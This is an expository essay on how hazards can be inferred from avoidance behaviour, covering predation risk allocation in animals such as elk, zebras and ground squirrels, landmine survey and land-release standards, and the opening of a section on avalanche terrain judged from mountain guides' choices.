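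If we remove the invented animal's food requirement and give each unit of food a fixed value, it can weigh food against danger separately at each moment. The length of the dangerous periods then no longer affects its effort in them. If its effort is 0.16 in danger and 0.64 in safety, its average effort falls from 0.59 to 0.26 as danger grows from 10% to 80% of the time. This animal's caution is a steadier guide to danger, and frequent danger lowers its weight.

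In *How do marine snails (Nucella lapillus) respond to the frequency of high predation risk*, Luttbeg, Trussell and Matassa (2011) found a similar effect in snails exposed to signs of crabs. The snails ate and grew less when danger was more common. In the paper's simulations, assuming that fitness rises steadily with size and that prey have imperfect information about danger reversed Lima and Bednekoff's prediction. The simulated animals then fed less in both dangerous and safer periods as danger became more common.

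Later simulations complicate this. In *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*, Luttbeg (2015) found that the original pattern could also appear when fitness rose steadily, and could persist with fairly unreliable information. The pattern arose from the animals' energy reserves and the number of feeding periods left in the season, not from any expectation about future danger. If Luttbeg is right, frequent danger leaves an animal short of food, and hunger makes it take more risks. This partly answers Beauchamp and Ruxton (2011), who argued in *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis* that animals may lack the mental abilities to respond optimally to changing danger.

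### Mixed results and a rival explanation

*The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009) reviewed the published tests and found only mixed support for the hypothesis. Experiments that gave prey more time to learn the pattern of danger were more likely to support it. Lack of time does not obviously explain the tadpoles' result, because they had lived with their pattern for 18 of their 24 days when the counting began.

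*Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto, 2010) also discusses the possibility that danger changes an animal's behaviour only when it fills a certain share of the animal's time. Below that threshold, the animal still has plenty of time to eat in safety. Most laboratory experiments compare only two frequencies of danger, and both may fall below the threshold. Some experiments are also so short that the animals may not need to eat during them. The threshold could differ between species, which might explain why one species of crayfish behaved as predicted and a close relative did not. But unless researchers measure the threshold independently, they can use it to explain away almost any negative result.

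Some reported support for risk allocation is also weaker than it sounds. *Wild crickets can adjust escaping speed under varying predation cues* presents its findings as support on the ground that responses to predators should depend on context, but almost any theory of fear would predict that.

A further difficulty is habituation, in which an animal learns that something it keeps meeting is harmless. Birds in busy parks let people come closer than birds in quiet parks do. They may have habituated, or they may still perceive people as dangerous but have no time to flee from all of them. On a hazard map, the birds' calm would indicate a safe place in the first case and frequent perceived danger in the second.

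Rodriguez-Prieto and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by studying blackbirds in city parks, where visitor numbers changed over the day in a different pattern at each park. Birds are unlikely to habituate every morning and lose that habituation every afternoon, but they can change how they allocate risk that quickly. The researchers also approached the birds with a radio-controlled vehicle, which the birds had had no chance to get used to. They concluded that both processes contributed to the birds' tameness.

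### Elk and wolves in Yellowstone

Elk are a better test of risk allocation than birds among park visitors, because wolves kill elk regularly and elk therefore have little reason to learn to treat them as harmless. *Time and space in general models of antipredator response* (Creel, Winnie and colleagues, 2008) reports observations of elk over four winters at three sites in the Greater Yellowstone Ecosystem. Wolves were frequently present in the Northern Range, came and went in the Gallatin Canyon, and were absent from the Elkhorn Mountains.

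After allowing for herd size and composition, Creel and colleagues found that elk were more vigilant in the Gallatin Canyon than in the Northern Range, although the background danger was lower in the canyon. Using vigilance to rank the two places by background danger would therefore have put them in the wrong order. The comparison involves only two places with wolves, which could differ in other ways that affect vigilance, but the result matches Lima and Bednekoff's model.

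Elk behaviour in the canyon also changed from day to day. Creel and Winnie (2005), in *Responses of elk herd size to fine-scale spatial and temporal variation*, found that herds were larger farther from cover, but only on days without wolves. A researcher who counted herds on a few days could therefore have seen this pattern or missed it.

Changes in danger within a single day matter just as much. Kohl, Stahler and colleagues (2018), in *Diel predator activity drives a dynamic landscape of fear*, used satellite collars to study elk and wolves across nearly 1,000 square kilometres of northern Yellowstone. Collars on 27 elk recorded a position about every five hours during the winters of 2001 to 2004. Hourly positions from 21 wolves, collected between 2004 and 2013, showed that wolves moved most in the morning and evening. Although the elk and wolf records barely overlapped in time, the wolves'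 daily rhythm closely matched the timing of 502 daylight encounters between wolves and elk that observers saw between 1995 and 2003.

Kohl and colleagues compared each place an elk went with three others it could have reached, based on how far and in which directions it usually moved. They used maps of past kills, predicted kills and open grassland to test whether the elk had chosen the more dangerous ground. Elk avoided risky places when wolves were active and favoured them when wolves were not, entering them most often between ten at night and five in the morning.

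When Kohl and colleagues left the time of day out of the analysis, most of this avoidance disappeared from the results. At the high end of the scale, elk seemed to prefer places with more kills and more open ground. A mapper who relied on avoidance would have marked some of the wolves' main killing grounds as safe. Kohl and colleagues say they would have wrongly concluded that the elk had little fear of risky places.

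Wolf activity may not fully explain when the elk used the risky ground. The wolves moved even less by day than at night, yet the elk came mainly at night. The elk's feeding rhythm may also have contributed, but the collars could not show whether an elk was grazing or resting. *Linking anti‐predator behaviour to prey demography reveals limited risk effects* (2013) does provide separate evidence that elk respond to wolves at close range, finding that they moved more and became more vigilant when wolves came within a kilometre.

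### What an average over the day conceals

Suppose a meadow is dangerous for 8 hours a day. Elk are there 5% of the time during those hours and 35% of the time during the other 16, for a daily average of 25%. A second meadow, with the same food and no dangerous hours, might have elk 25% of the time at every hour of the day. A map of average use would show the two meadows as identical.

Seed trays left out all night can have a similar problem, because a mouse can leave a tray while an owl is hunting and return when the owl has gone. The seeds left in the morning reflect the safest part of the night more than the most dangerous part, so the map understates the danger. Emptying and refilling the tray every few hours would reveal more, but the extra visits could disturb the mice.

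*Dynamic landscapes of fear* (Palmer, Gaynor and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence that many animals use dangerous places at safer times. In a Minnesota study, white-tailed deer avoided feeding at wolf-scented spots only around dawn and dusk, when wolves hunt. Because researchers placed the scent there, this is stronger evidence than the elk data that the predator caused the avoidance. Vicuñas, wild relatives of the llama, avoid vegetated ground at night, when pumas hunt there, but favour it by day.

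Other dangers change over months. In Shark Bay, Australia, tiger sharks hunt in the shallows for part of the year. While the sharks are there, dolphins move to deeper water with less food. When the sharks leave, the dolphins spread out according to where the food is. A survey during the months without sharks would find no sign of the danger.

The prey's needs also change with the seasons. In summer, European roe deer use the forest by day and avoid it at night, when lynx hunt there. In winter, food is so scarce that the deer have to use the forest day and night. A map of danger based on their winter behaviour would miss the lynx, which still hunt there at night.

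### What a mapper has to record

To map hazards from animals' caution, researchers need to know the animals' past exposure to danger, including how often predators came and how long they stayed. Without that history, calm animals could mean either that a place is safe or that danger there is too common to avoid. Predator collars, cameras and scent marks can help researchers reconstruct the history. In an experiment, it includes the animals' living conditions before the first trial.

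The mapper also needs to know how much food the animals require and how long they need to find it. Body weight and fat give some indication. Fat elephant seals rest in the dark, safer depths, but thin ones spend more time feeding in dangerous water nearer the surface. Molina, Smith and colleagues similarly found in *Food limitation reduces risk avoidance by prey* that food shortage made prey avoid risk less, although predators did not kill more of them.

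Finally, the mapper should observe the same animals in the same place at several times that match the predator's activity. Comparing day with night would have blurred the pattern in Yellowstone, where the wolves were most active around dawn and dusk. Repeated observations also remove some of the effect of the animals' history. In the first three rows of the table, the invented animal feeds four times as hard in safety as in danger, however long the danger lasts, and this matches the fourfold difference in attacks. But the match depends on how the death rate rises with feeding effort. If it rose with the cube of effort instead of the square, the animal would feed only twice as hard in safety, and a mapper who assumed the square would conclude that attacks were only twice as frequent in the dangerous periods.

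## When animals fear the wrong places

Even a well-fed animal with plenty of time can be cautious in a safe place or careless in a dangerous one. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to measure danger independently of the prey's behaviour, such as by recording where predators live, where they make kills, or which prey survive.

### Two comparisons with wolves

Olson, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk From Mexican Wolves and Mountain Lions Influences Elk Foraging Behavior*, found that elk were more cautious where they were more likely to meet wolves. The researchers made 595 timed observations of feeding elk in Arizona and New Mexico. They mapped the chance of meeting wolves from pack sizes, the habitats wolves prefer and the movements of collared wolves, about half the population. They based a second map on the terrain at places where wolves had killed elk.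 By either map, elk in riskier places fed less and spent more time on "intense vigilance", in which an elk stops chewing to watch and listen.

However, the agreement was weak. Olson and colleagues scored statistical models on how well they predicted observations left out of the fitting. Adding the map of wolf encounters to a model that already included season, time of day and herd size improved the score by 1.0, with a standard error of 2.7, so the map helped little. When the researchers scanned whole herds, the share of vigilant elk did not clearly rise with the chance of meeting wolves. More of the herd was feeding, and less was vigilant, if a collared wolf had been nearby in the past day. The researchers trust the individual observations more because a scan records each elk for only an instant.

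*Weak spatiotemporal response of prey to predation risk* reports much less agreement for elk in Yellowstone over four winters, 2012 to 2015. For each hour of the day, the study tested whether individual elk used safer places than expected. On average, 1.4% of elk used places with less wolf activity than expected, none used places with fewer kills, and 10.4% used less open ground. The share using less open ground peaked at 14.9% between noon and one o'clock. Yellowstone's wolves are most active around dawn and dusk, so the elk may have been among the trees for some reason other than wolves.

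Kohl and colleagues did find that elk in the park avoided risky ground when wolves were active. But they used a different method and data from a decade earlier, so either a change in the elk or the difference in method could explain why the results differ. In Scandinavia, Sand and colleagues found no clear sign that moose avoided wolves. They counted droppings, which cannot show whether moose avoided risky ground only at dawn and dusk.

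Prey may be right about danger even when their behavior disagrees with a map of kills. Wolves can kill elk only where there are elk. If elk gather on good winter pasture, wolves will follow and kill some of them there, and the elk will then seem to prefer dangerous ground. The openness of the ground does not depend on where elk gather, which may be partly why the Yellowstone study found more avoidance when it used openness to measure danger, though openness is a less direct measure than kills.

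Records of kills can be sparse too. *Beyond the encounter* maps kill sites using 104 elk killed between 2002 and 2016, 37 of them by wolves.

Survival data are no easier to interpret. Olson and colleagues cite a study of mountain goats that found no relationship between vigilance and fitness. Vigilance could still protect goats if those in the most danger are the most vigilant, because its benefit could cancel out the extra danger.

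### Signs of caution that disagree

An earlier study of elk living with Mexican wolves shows that animals can look cautious by one sign and not by another. *Behavioral trade‐offs and multitasking by elk in relation to predation risk* (Farley, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) reports 709 daytime observations of adult females, including resting ones. Vigilance rose with the risk from wolves, but so did feeding. Around midday, when wolves were less active, elk in risky areas rested less and fed more. In the morning and evening they watched more and fed slightly less.

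Olson and colleagues chose elk that were already feeding, so their observations of individual elk could not show whether elk gave up rest to feed. A map based on vigilance would have marked the wolves' areas as dangerous, but one based on total feeding time would have marked them as safe.

Neither the vigilance nor the flight distance of the Tanzanian zebras clearly followed the lions' range, and in mixed herds the two measures also conflicted with each other. Chen and colleagues found that zebras with another species between them and the herd's edge were 46% less vigilant than zebras at the edge, yet herds that included more other species ran from an approaching person at a greater distance. Zebras in larger groups were also less vigilant, whereas Morelli, Benedetti and colleagues (2019) found in *Contagious fear* that birds' escape behaviour increased with flock size.

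Such conflicts arise partly because each measure responds to more than one thing. Male zebras were 78% more vigilant than yearlings, possibly because the males were watching rivals. Lions ambush zebras, while illegal hunters in the area use motorbikes to chase animals, so a zebra's reaction to a person on foot may reveal little about lions.

Recorded roars did roughly double the zebras' vigilance. The daytime observations may have missed differences that appear at night, when lions are most active. The map of the lions' range, which showed only whether lions were present or absent, could also have hidden a finer pattern. Chen and colleagues cite a study of five African species in which distance from predators predicted vigilance better than whether predators were present.

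### Fear of harmless people

American Scientist's *A Landscape of Fear of Humans* (2022) describes an experiment in which the ecologist Justine Smith played recordings to pumas feeding on carcasses in California. One puma kept eating through recordings of frog calls but fled when it heard a man talking about a court case. Overall, pumas fed far less when they heard people than when they heard frogs. A map based on the pumas' feeding would have marked a hazard at a harmless loudspeaker. The pumas' fear was still reasonable, because people kill pumas and a puma can't tell from a voice whether the person is a hunter.

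People can also make a place safer for prey by keeping predators away. *Human presence shifts the landscape of fear for a free‐living mammal* compares ground squirrels in a Californian park in the summers of 2019 and 2020. People and dogs visited the study area at similar rates in both years, but during the pandemic in 2020 they concentrated at its southern end.

In 2019, squirrels were scarcer where people and dogs were common, but the squirrels there left less food in the trays. People would therefore have looked like a hazard on a map of where squirrels spent their time, but like protection on a map of leftover food. The researchers favour the view that people offered protection, because raptors avoided people in both years.

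In 2020, but not in 2019, squirrels left more food where raptors were common. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect of raptors on leftovers rose from −0.01, indistinguishable from zero, to 0.11, and the effect of people and dogs rose from −0.17 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that the squirrels had lost some of the protection people gave them. That conclusion rests on two summers at a site of about one hectare. The paper is also inconsistent about raptors, since the results section reports visits at twice the 2019 rate but the discussion describes total raptor activity as unchanged. If visits did double, the increase could explain much of the extra fear.

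The food left in the trays also didn't show the danger from rattlesnakes, which eat ground squirrels. In both years, squirrels left slightly less food where rattlesnakes were common, probably because raptors hunt both squirrels and snakes, so both may shelter near people. An ecologist judging by the leftovers alone would have rated these places slightly safer than average.

Fear of people can also hide differences in danger from other predators. American Scientist reports that deer in a Pennsylvania forest surrounded by more forest were more vigilant when predators were more abundant. In forests surrounded by farms and towns, vigilance was unrelated to predator abundance. Risk allocation could explain this if disturbance from people makes danger seem almost constant to the deer.

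### Predators that prey do not recognise

Unfamiliar predators cause the opposite error, because prey do not avoid a hazard they do not recognise. *From tameness to wariness* tested this with lizards from Menorca and its surrounding islets. All three tested populations of the native species, *Podarcis lilfordi*, reacted to snake scent no differently than to an odourless control, although they faced different levels of predation. The species has disappeared from Menorca's main island, where people had introduced predators.

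The lizards may have lost the ability to recognise snakes by scent, or they may never have had it. They might still recognise a snake by sight, which the scent test could not show. An introduced lizard, *Podarcis siculus*, reacted to the scent of one snake by moving in slow motion and waving its tail. Another introduced lizard did not react to that snake's scent, even though the two species live alongside each other across the island. So living near a predator does not guarantee that prey will recognise its scent.

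Failing to recognise predators can be disastrous. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* gives an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have occurred on islands, and attributes this largely to island animals' vulnerability to introduced predators and human hunters. The calmness of animals on a remote island is therefore poor evidence that a newly arrived predator is harmless.

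People have also created hazards that animals misunderstand or cannot detect. *Mismatch Between Risk and Response May Amplify Lethal and Non-lethal Effects* (2021) gives examples of animals failing to detect a danger, to recognise it, or to respond to it well. Birds fail to detect windows, and fish fail to detect nearly invisible nets. Snakes detect warm roads but are attracted to them. A deer may recognise an oncoming car as a threat and freeze, which can hide it from a predator but makes a collision more likely. The behaviour of the birds, fish and snakes would give an observer no warning of the hazard.

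### Fear that outlasts a predator

Animals can also keep their defences after a predator has gone. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* examines how island pitvipers respond to signs of predators. Two of the species have been isolated from the mainland for 11,000 years but still have their defensive behaviours. The study also cites evidence that California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after the two were separated.

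Fears that outlast a danger can put false hazards on a map, but only where something triggers them. If squirrels react to a rattlesnake that a researcher shows them, this proves that they recognise snakes, but not that they avoid particular places when no snake is there. A false hazard would appear if, for example, they still avoided thick grass because snakes once hid in it.

It is often hard to be sure that the danger has gone. The pitvipers may still face some predator, or 11,000 years may be too short for them to lose their defences. A defence against an absent predator may also survive because it works against one that remains. *What Need for Speed?* found that lizards sprinted slowest on islands with no predators, fastest on islands with predatory mammals, and at intermediate speeds on islands with only other kinds of predator. This pattern suggests that one remaining predator can preserve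 such a defence, although sprint speed is not a measure of caution.

Unexplained wariness can lead researchers to a real hazard. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, the researchers chased lizards on islands and on the nearby mainland peninsula. On the islands 58.2% escaped, compared with 14.4% on the peninsula, even though island animals are usually tamer. The researchers suggest that people had been collecting the island lizards.

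Cats are another possible cause, since some islands had cats and others had them until they were eradicated. San Francisco, the one island that did not fit the pattern, had never had cats. So the lizards' wariness could be a response to collectors, to cats still on the island, or to cats that had been eradicated.

### When false alarms are worth the cost

A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose fleeing costs an animal 1 unit of fitness, being caught costs 100, and fleeing always saves it. If p is the chance that a threat is real, staying costs 100p on average. The animal should therefore flee whenever

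100p > 1, or p > 1%

If each alarm has a 2% chance of being real, about 98 of every 100 alarms will be false. Over those 100 alarms, an animal loses 100 units if it always flees and about 200 if it always stays. It does better by fleeing, even if it knows the exact odds.

If the animal flees, an observer who knows this threshold can conclude only that it puts the chance of an attack above 1%, since it would also flee at 60%. If the animal stays, it must put the chance below 1%, so staying can be stronger evidence of safety than fleeing is of danger, provided the animal recognises the predator.

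Researchers can look for sensible over-caution by checking whether animals adjust to how much they lose by fleeing. If that loss doubles, the threshold in the example rises to 2%, and the animal should ignore more weak signs of danger. The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none* describes this pattern in semipalmated sandpipers. The birds can double their weight before migration, which makes flying take more energy, and they give fewer false alarms as they get heavier. The timing fits the theory, although the birds could also have learned over the weeks which signs were harmless.

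Caution becomes an error when an animal overestimates the danger or keeps following a rule that no longer helps it. Suppose an animal flees from every large approaching shape because 2% of them used to be predators. If walkers then become so common that only one shape in 1,000 is a predator, 1,000 flights will lose the animal 1,000 units and save it only 100. *Mismatch Between Risk and Response May Amplify Lethal and Non-lethal Effects* argues that constant human disturbance can make too much caution harmful in this way.

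Chen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may also help explain why the zebras they studied were about equally vigilant everywhere. If a zebra can't tell whether lions are nearby, and lions may turn up anywhere, it could be sensible to keep watch everywhere.

### How one alarm becomes many

False alarms are common in animal groups. *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* notes that they substantially outnumber true ones in some bird flocks. A bird that sees its neighbour take off may not know why, but waiting to find out could leave it alone with a predator. *Where does a flock end from an information perspective?* describes how information can degrade as it passes between neighbours, so that birds mistake a harmless departure for an escape.

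Romey and Lamb (2015), in *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms*, presented a sign of a predator to groups of 24 whirligig beetles, varying how many beetles could see. One or two sighted beetles were not enough to make the group scatter, but four usually were. An observer who counted 24 fleeing beetles as 24 sightings of danger could therefore be overcounting sixfold. Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015), in *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups*, likewise found that a small percentage of the fish in a school could start an escape wave.

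A group's flight is a more reliable sign of danger when several animals must be alarmed before the group flees. Suppose each of 24 beetles has an independent 1% chance of startling at nothing in a given minute. If one startled beetle could scatter the group, the chance of a false alarm in that minute would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. If it took four, the chance would be about one in 11,000. This protection fails if the same harmless shadow startles several beetles at once.

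Groups differ in how well they filter out false alarms. *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers* gives a reason to expect more false alarms in larger groups, which contain more animals that could make a mistake. Yet Stanford University's *Flock Defense* describes flocks of fewer than four birds as so skittish that they fed poorly. The magazine Nautilus reports a study in which fish were good at ignoring false alarms, apparently because the group waited briefly to see whether an alarm grew stronger.

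Animals that flee together are not always copying one another. *Fine-scale tracking reveals visual field use for predator detection and escape* found that the rest of a pigeon flock flew earlier when the first bird to look directly at a sign of a predator did so earlier. But most of the other birds had probably seen the threat for themselves, so treating the flock's flight as a single observation would discard some information.

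With enough groups, researchers can estimate how much the animals' behaviour overlaps. Chen and colleagues observed about six zebras in each of 202 herds. Herd identity accounted for about 70% of the variation in vigilance that their other measurements left unexplained. A standard correction divides the number of animals by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number observed per group and r is the similarity within groups:

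1,257 / (1 + 5.2 × 0.7) ≈ 270

So the 1,257 zebras provided about as much information as 270 independent ones. The correction applies whether the zebras copied each other or shared the same surroundings.

### The case for watching prey

In *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation*, Brown and Kotler claim that the food a forager demands for taking a risk often indicates danger more accurately than observed deaths do. Deaths can be rare at a dangerous place because prey avoid it. A feeding animal may also take account of its chances of escape, which the location of a predator's collar does not reveal. Foraging data can be quicker to collect, too. Farley and colleagues saw predators affect the elk's behaviour on only four occasions in two years of fieldwork, whereas about 100 trays in the ground squirrel study produced a map of the whole site in a morning.

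The elk and zebra studies measured vigilance, flight and movement rather than leftover food, so they do not refute the claim. The ground squirrel study is a closer test. The food left in its trays reflected raptor activity in one summer but not the other, and did not reveal rattlesnakes in either. Trays would work even worse for a predator that the prey did not recognise.

Brown and Kotler's claim is therefore most plausible for predators that the prey know well, at sites where researchers have accounted for food, company and shelter. A direct test would measure leftover food at many sites, along with deaths per hour that prey spent there. Researchers could then see which measure better predicted each site's death rate the following year.

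## Minefields and the land that people avoid

Minefields allow a more direct test of whether caution matches danger, because clearance teams eventually search some of the ground that people avoid. Villagers near an old front line may leave good fields unplanted for fear of mines, and surveyors count the empty fields as evidence of mines. If a team later searches the fields, it finds out whether the villagers were right.

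The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes the International Mine Action Standards, which national authorities adapt to their own countries. One of these standards, *Land Release* (2009, amended in 2019), sets out how a country should decide which land contains explosives and which is safe to use. It covers unexploded shells, cluster munitions and booby traps as well as mines.

### How an area comes under suspicion

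The process usually starts with a non-technical survey, in which surveyors collect evidence without entering ground that might be dangerous. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which trains surveyors, describes the steps in *A Guide to Non-Technical Survey* (2019). The team first reviews maps, accident reports, earlier surveys and requests from the community at a desk. Sometimes this review is enough, for instance if a minefield's recorded coordinates turn out to be several kilometres out at sea.

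Otherwise the team meets the villagers, decides with their help which sites to visit, and then questions people there and inspects the ground from a safe place. It judges how reliable each piece of information is and writes a report, which must pass a check for errors before it enters the national database.

Indirect evidence makes a place a suspected hazardous area, and direct evidence makes it a confirmed hazardous area. National authorities set the exact criteria, but UNMAS gives examples:

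| Source of evidence | Indirect: the area is suspected | Direct: the area is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Potentially productive land is not in use | None listed |
| Accidents | The place of the explosion is uncertain | The place of the explosion is known |
| Minelaying records | Their reliability is doubtful or unchecked | Earlier operations showed that they were reliable |
| Witnesses | Residents or former fighters report mines | None listed |
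| The ground itself | Fighting took place there | Mine parts, fragments, craters, fences or warning signs are visible |

Unused land can put an area on the hazard map, but surveyors need more evidence to confirm the hazard. A mine detonated by an animal counts as direct evidence. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of an international campaign against mines and cluster munitions, describes mines maiming elephants along the border between Myanmar and Bangladesh. Such an injury is better evidence of a mine than a village avoiding the land, because the injury does not depend on what anyone believed.

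UNMAS also warns that "fear on its own is not legitimate evidence of contamination". This is hard to reconcile with counting unused land as evidence, since fear is often why the land is unused. Surveyors could follow both rules by asking why people are afraid. If a farmer avoids a field because a neighbour's cow died in an explosion there, the surveyor can investigate the explosion. If the farmer is only copying the neighbours, the empty field adds no new evidence.

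Surveyors should not mark a place as suspected merely because they cannot reach it or know little about it. They should also draw boundaries around the evidence, so that one accident in a valley does not put the whole valley off limits.

### Cancellation, reduction and clearance

Land can leave the hazard map in three ways, each with its own name in the statistics:

- Surveyors cancel land when a non-technical survey finds no evidence of explosives there.
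- They reduce land when a technical survey, which physically investigates the ground, finds no evidence.
- Teams clear land by removing or destroying all the specified explosives down to an agreed depth.

Gray (2014) explains in *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series* that only land already mapped as hazardous can be cancelled. If a villager reports a new minefield and surveyors find no evidence of it, they record the visit but do not add the land to the cancelled total. Otherwise a programme could improve its figures by cancelling land that nobody had seriously suspected of being hazardous.

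A typical task goes from non-technical survey to technical survey to clearance, though the order can vary and a task may move back and forth between these stages. The area confirmed by technical survey is normally smaller than the suspected area. But GICHD warns that it is a common mistake to assume this will always happen, because new evidence can show that a minefield is larger than anyone thought. Clearance also provides evidence, since the positions of the mines help a team decide where the minefield ends and when to stop.

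Cost is one reason for starting with interviews. Sri Lanka's national standard, SLNMAC's *SLNMAS 04.10* (2024), describes non-technical survey as cheap compared with the other two stages and requires it before any physical work on hazardous land.

### How much the maps overstated

GICHD (2011) gives figures from a 2004 study of 15 mine-action programmes. Of the 292 square kilometres that the programmes physically cleared, only 2%, or about 6 square kilometres, was contaminated. Teams therefore cleared roughly 50 square metres for every square metre that was contaminated.

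Some of this excess was unavoidable, because a team that does not know exactly where the mines are has to search the ground around them. The 2% is also a poor measure of the villagers' accuracy, because surveyors drew the boundaries from several kinds of evidence and may have added wide margins of their own. The study does show that being inside a mapped hazard area was weak evidence that any particular patch of ground held explosives.

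The amount of land that surveyors cancel is another sign of overstatement. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), countries in the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it (about 890 square kilometres) through non-technical survey, which involves no physical search. The Monitor describes all the released land as "contaminated", although surveyors released most of it because they found no evidence of contamination.

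That leaves about 220 square kilometres for technical survey and clearance together. The Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a charity that clears mines, summarises a separate count in *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025). Teams cleared 175.39 square kilometres worldwide in 2024, of which almost 93%, or about 163 square kilometres, was in treaty countries. If the two counts are comparable, technical survey accounted for roughly 60 square kilometres. Surveyors in these countries cancelled more than five square kilometres for each one that teams cleared.

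MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025, about 7% less than in 2024, and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. That is an average of about one mine per 1,400 square metres, though mines are rarely spread so evenly. The total area that countries cleared or otherwise released also fell in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

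Cancelling land in bulk partly means correcting old surveys. In Cambodia, a new non-technical survey replaces the earlier surveys of the same area and can release land from suspicion. *CMAS 15 Land Release*, a standard from Cambodia's mine-action authority (CMAA), replaced a 2006 policy that had done too little to direct clearance teams to confirmed threats.

Hazard maps can also omit contaminated land. In 2024 the known contaminated area grew in seven treaty countries because people found previously unknown contamination. An error rate is harder to calculate from these discoveries because nobody knows how much mined land is still unmapped.

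### Empty fields and farmed minefields

Avoidance can mislead surveyors in both directions. A hypothetical district of 100 fields shows how it can lead them to mark too much land. Five of the fields hold mines, and the villagers know which ones and avoid them. Another 20 are safe but unused, some because their owners fled the war, some because two families are fighting over them, and the rest because of a rumour. A surveyor who marks every unused field as mined will mark 25, five times the true number.

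Now suppose that two of the mined fields belong to families with no other land, who farm them anyway. The surveyor marks 23 fields, only three of which hold mines, and passes the two mined fields being farmed as safe. The families' need for land has made the map worse, because a smaller share of the marked fields is dangerous and two dangerous fields are left off it.

Hunger makes foraging animals accept more danger, and poverty makes people do the same. ICBL-CMC describes residents who know that land may be mined but farm it because they have no other. Landmine Monitor lists deliberate risk-taking out of economic necessity among the main reasons men and boys are the most exposed to mines.

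On 4 May 2024 a mine injured three people smuggling cattle across the Myanmar border, one of them seriously. They left the animals behind and the next day sent two other people to fetch them, who also stepped on a mine. The first accident did not keep people away when there were cattle to recover. If those two had missed the mine, an observer would have seen people walking over the ground the day after an explosion and might have concluded that it was safe.

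People may also cross a minefield safely because they know a way through. The Arakan Army, an armed group, took control of Myanmar's side of the border in May 2024, made routes through the minefields and charged travellers for guides. One woman travelling for medical treatment paid 10,000 kyat (a little under five dollars) each for herself and her brother, and soldiers showed them a safe route. Steady foot traffic is good evidence that such a route is safe, but the ground a few metres to either side may still be full of mines.

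### When use without accidents shows that land is safe

How much an accident-free record is worth depends on how much of the ground people have touched. Take one of the 25 empty fields in the first version of the example, which has a 20% chance of being mined. Suppose it measures 100 metres by 100 metres and would hold ten randomly placed mines if it were mined. People start to cross it on a path half a metre wide. The path covers 0.5% of the field, so the chance that at least one mine lies under it is

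1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%

An accident-free path would only lower the chance that the field is mined from 20% to about 19%, even if walkers would certainly set off any mine under the path. Ten more years of walking the same path would hardly change this, because it would test no new ground.

Ploughing is a much better test. If a plough has an even chance of setting off each mine in a season, all ten would fail to explode in only one season in 1,024, so a season without an explosion would lower the chance that the field is mined from 20% to about one in 4,000. If a mined field held one mine instead of ten, the chance would fall only to 11%. Further seasons would help if each gave the mine another chance to explode, but the plough would never set off a mine buried below its reach.

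A person's weight is usually too little to set off an anti-vehicle mine, so a tractor may set one off and kill its driver in a field that people have crossed on foot for years. UNMAS asks surveyors to record which kinds of explosive they suspect in each area, which helps them judge how strongly past safe use suggests that the land is safe.

Even a good record can go out of date. South Korea's military said in 2024 that monsoon rain had swept away some North Korean mines. According to reports cited by ICBL-CMC, North Korea has also laid mines on Arrowhead Hill, where the two countries had previously worked together to clear mines.

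### How much evidence of safety is enough

Surveyors can never prove that a field holds no mines. UNMAS instead asks for "all reasonable effort", meaning enough work that doing more would be unreasonable given what it could be expected to achieve. Surveyors who find nothing must be able to show that their work would probably have turned up evidence if there had been any. Ten interviews with people who had never been near the field would fail this test, even if all ten firmly believed it was safe.

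UNMAS requires the same confidence in land whether surveyors cancel it, reduce it or clear it, but it leaves each country to define how much effort is reasonable. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* calls for national standards that clearly and specifically describe the criteria for cancelling and reducing land.

Suppose surveyors never find false evidence of mines on safe land, and a country wants at most a 0.5% chance that a field it releases is mined. A field with a 2% chance of being mined then needs a survey that finds evidence in about 75% of mined fields. A field with a 20% chance needs one that finds it in 98%. Interviews and records might be good enough for the first field, but the second would probably need a physical search.

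How useful the interviews are depends on who answers. Refugees returning after years away may not know where soldiers laid mines, and Landmine Monitor counts returnees among the groups at risk. UNMAS wants surveyors to get information from women, girls, boys and men, who may know different areas. A woman who collects firewood, for example, may have seen a hazard that a man who farms by the road has not.

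Surveyors also have a personal reason to overstate danger, since nobody blames them for marking a safe field as dangerous. UNMAS tries to weaken this incentive by recommending that an organisation not normally be liable for a missed mine if it followed the agreed procedure. The national authority takes responsibility for land it has accepted as safe.

Surveyors can learn from their mistakes once teams have physically searched the land. GICHD recommends comparing the information from each non-technical survey with what technical survey and clearance teams later find. If teams repeatedly follow a certain kind of rumour to land with no mines, surveyors can give that kind of rumour less weight next time.

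But the comparison covers only the land that somebody searches. Teams seldom dig up cancelled land, which made up most of the land released in 2024, so a mine that surveyors missed there may stay undetected until somebody comes across it or steps on it. UNMAS therefore recommends monitoring released land for explosives and checking whether local people are using it. If they still avoid it, a year without accidents is almost no evidence that the surveyors were right.

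## Avalanche terrain inferred from where mountain guides choose to ski

A clearance team can dig up a suspected field to find out whether villagers were right to avoid it. Avalanche slopes are harder to check because the hazard changes with the weather. Skiers usually set off the avalanches that catch them, so choosing where to ski is their main protection. In western Canada, professional guides make that choice every day for the customers of helicopter-skiing companies, and researchers use records of the guides' decisions to infer which terrain is dangerous.

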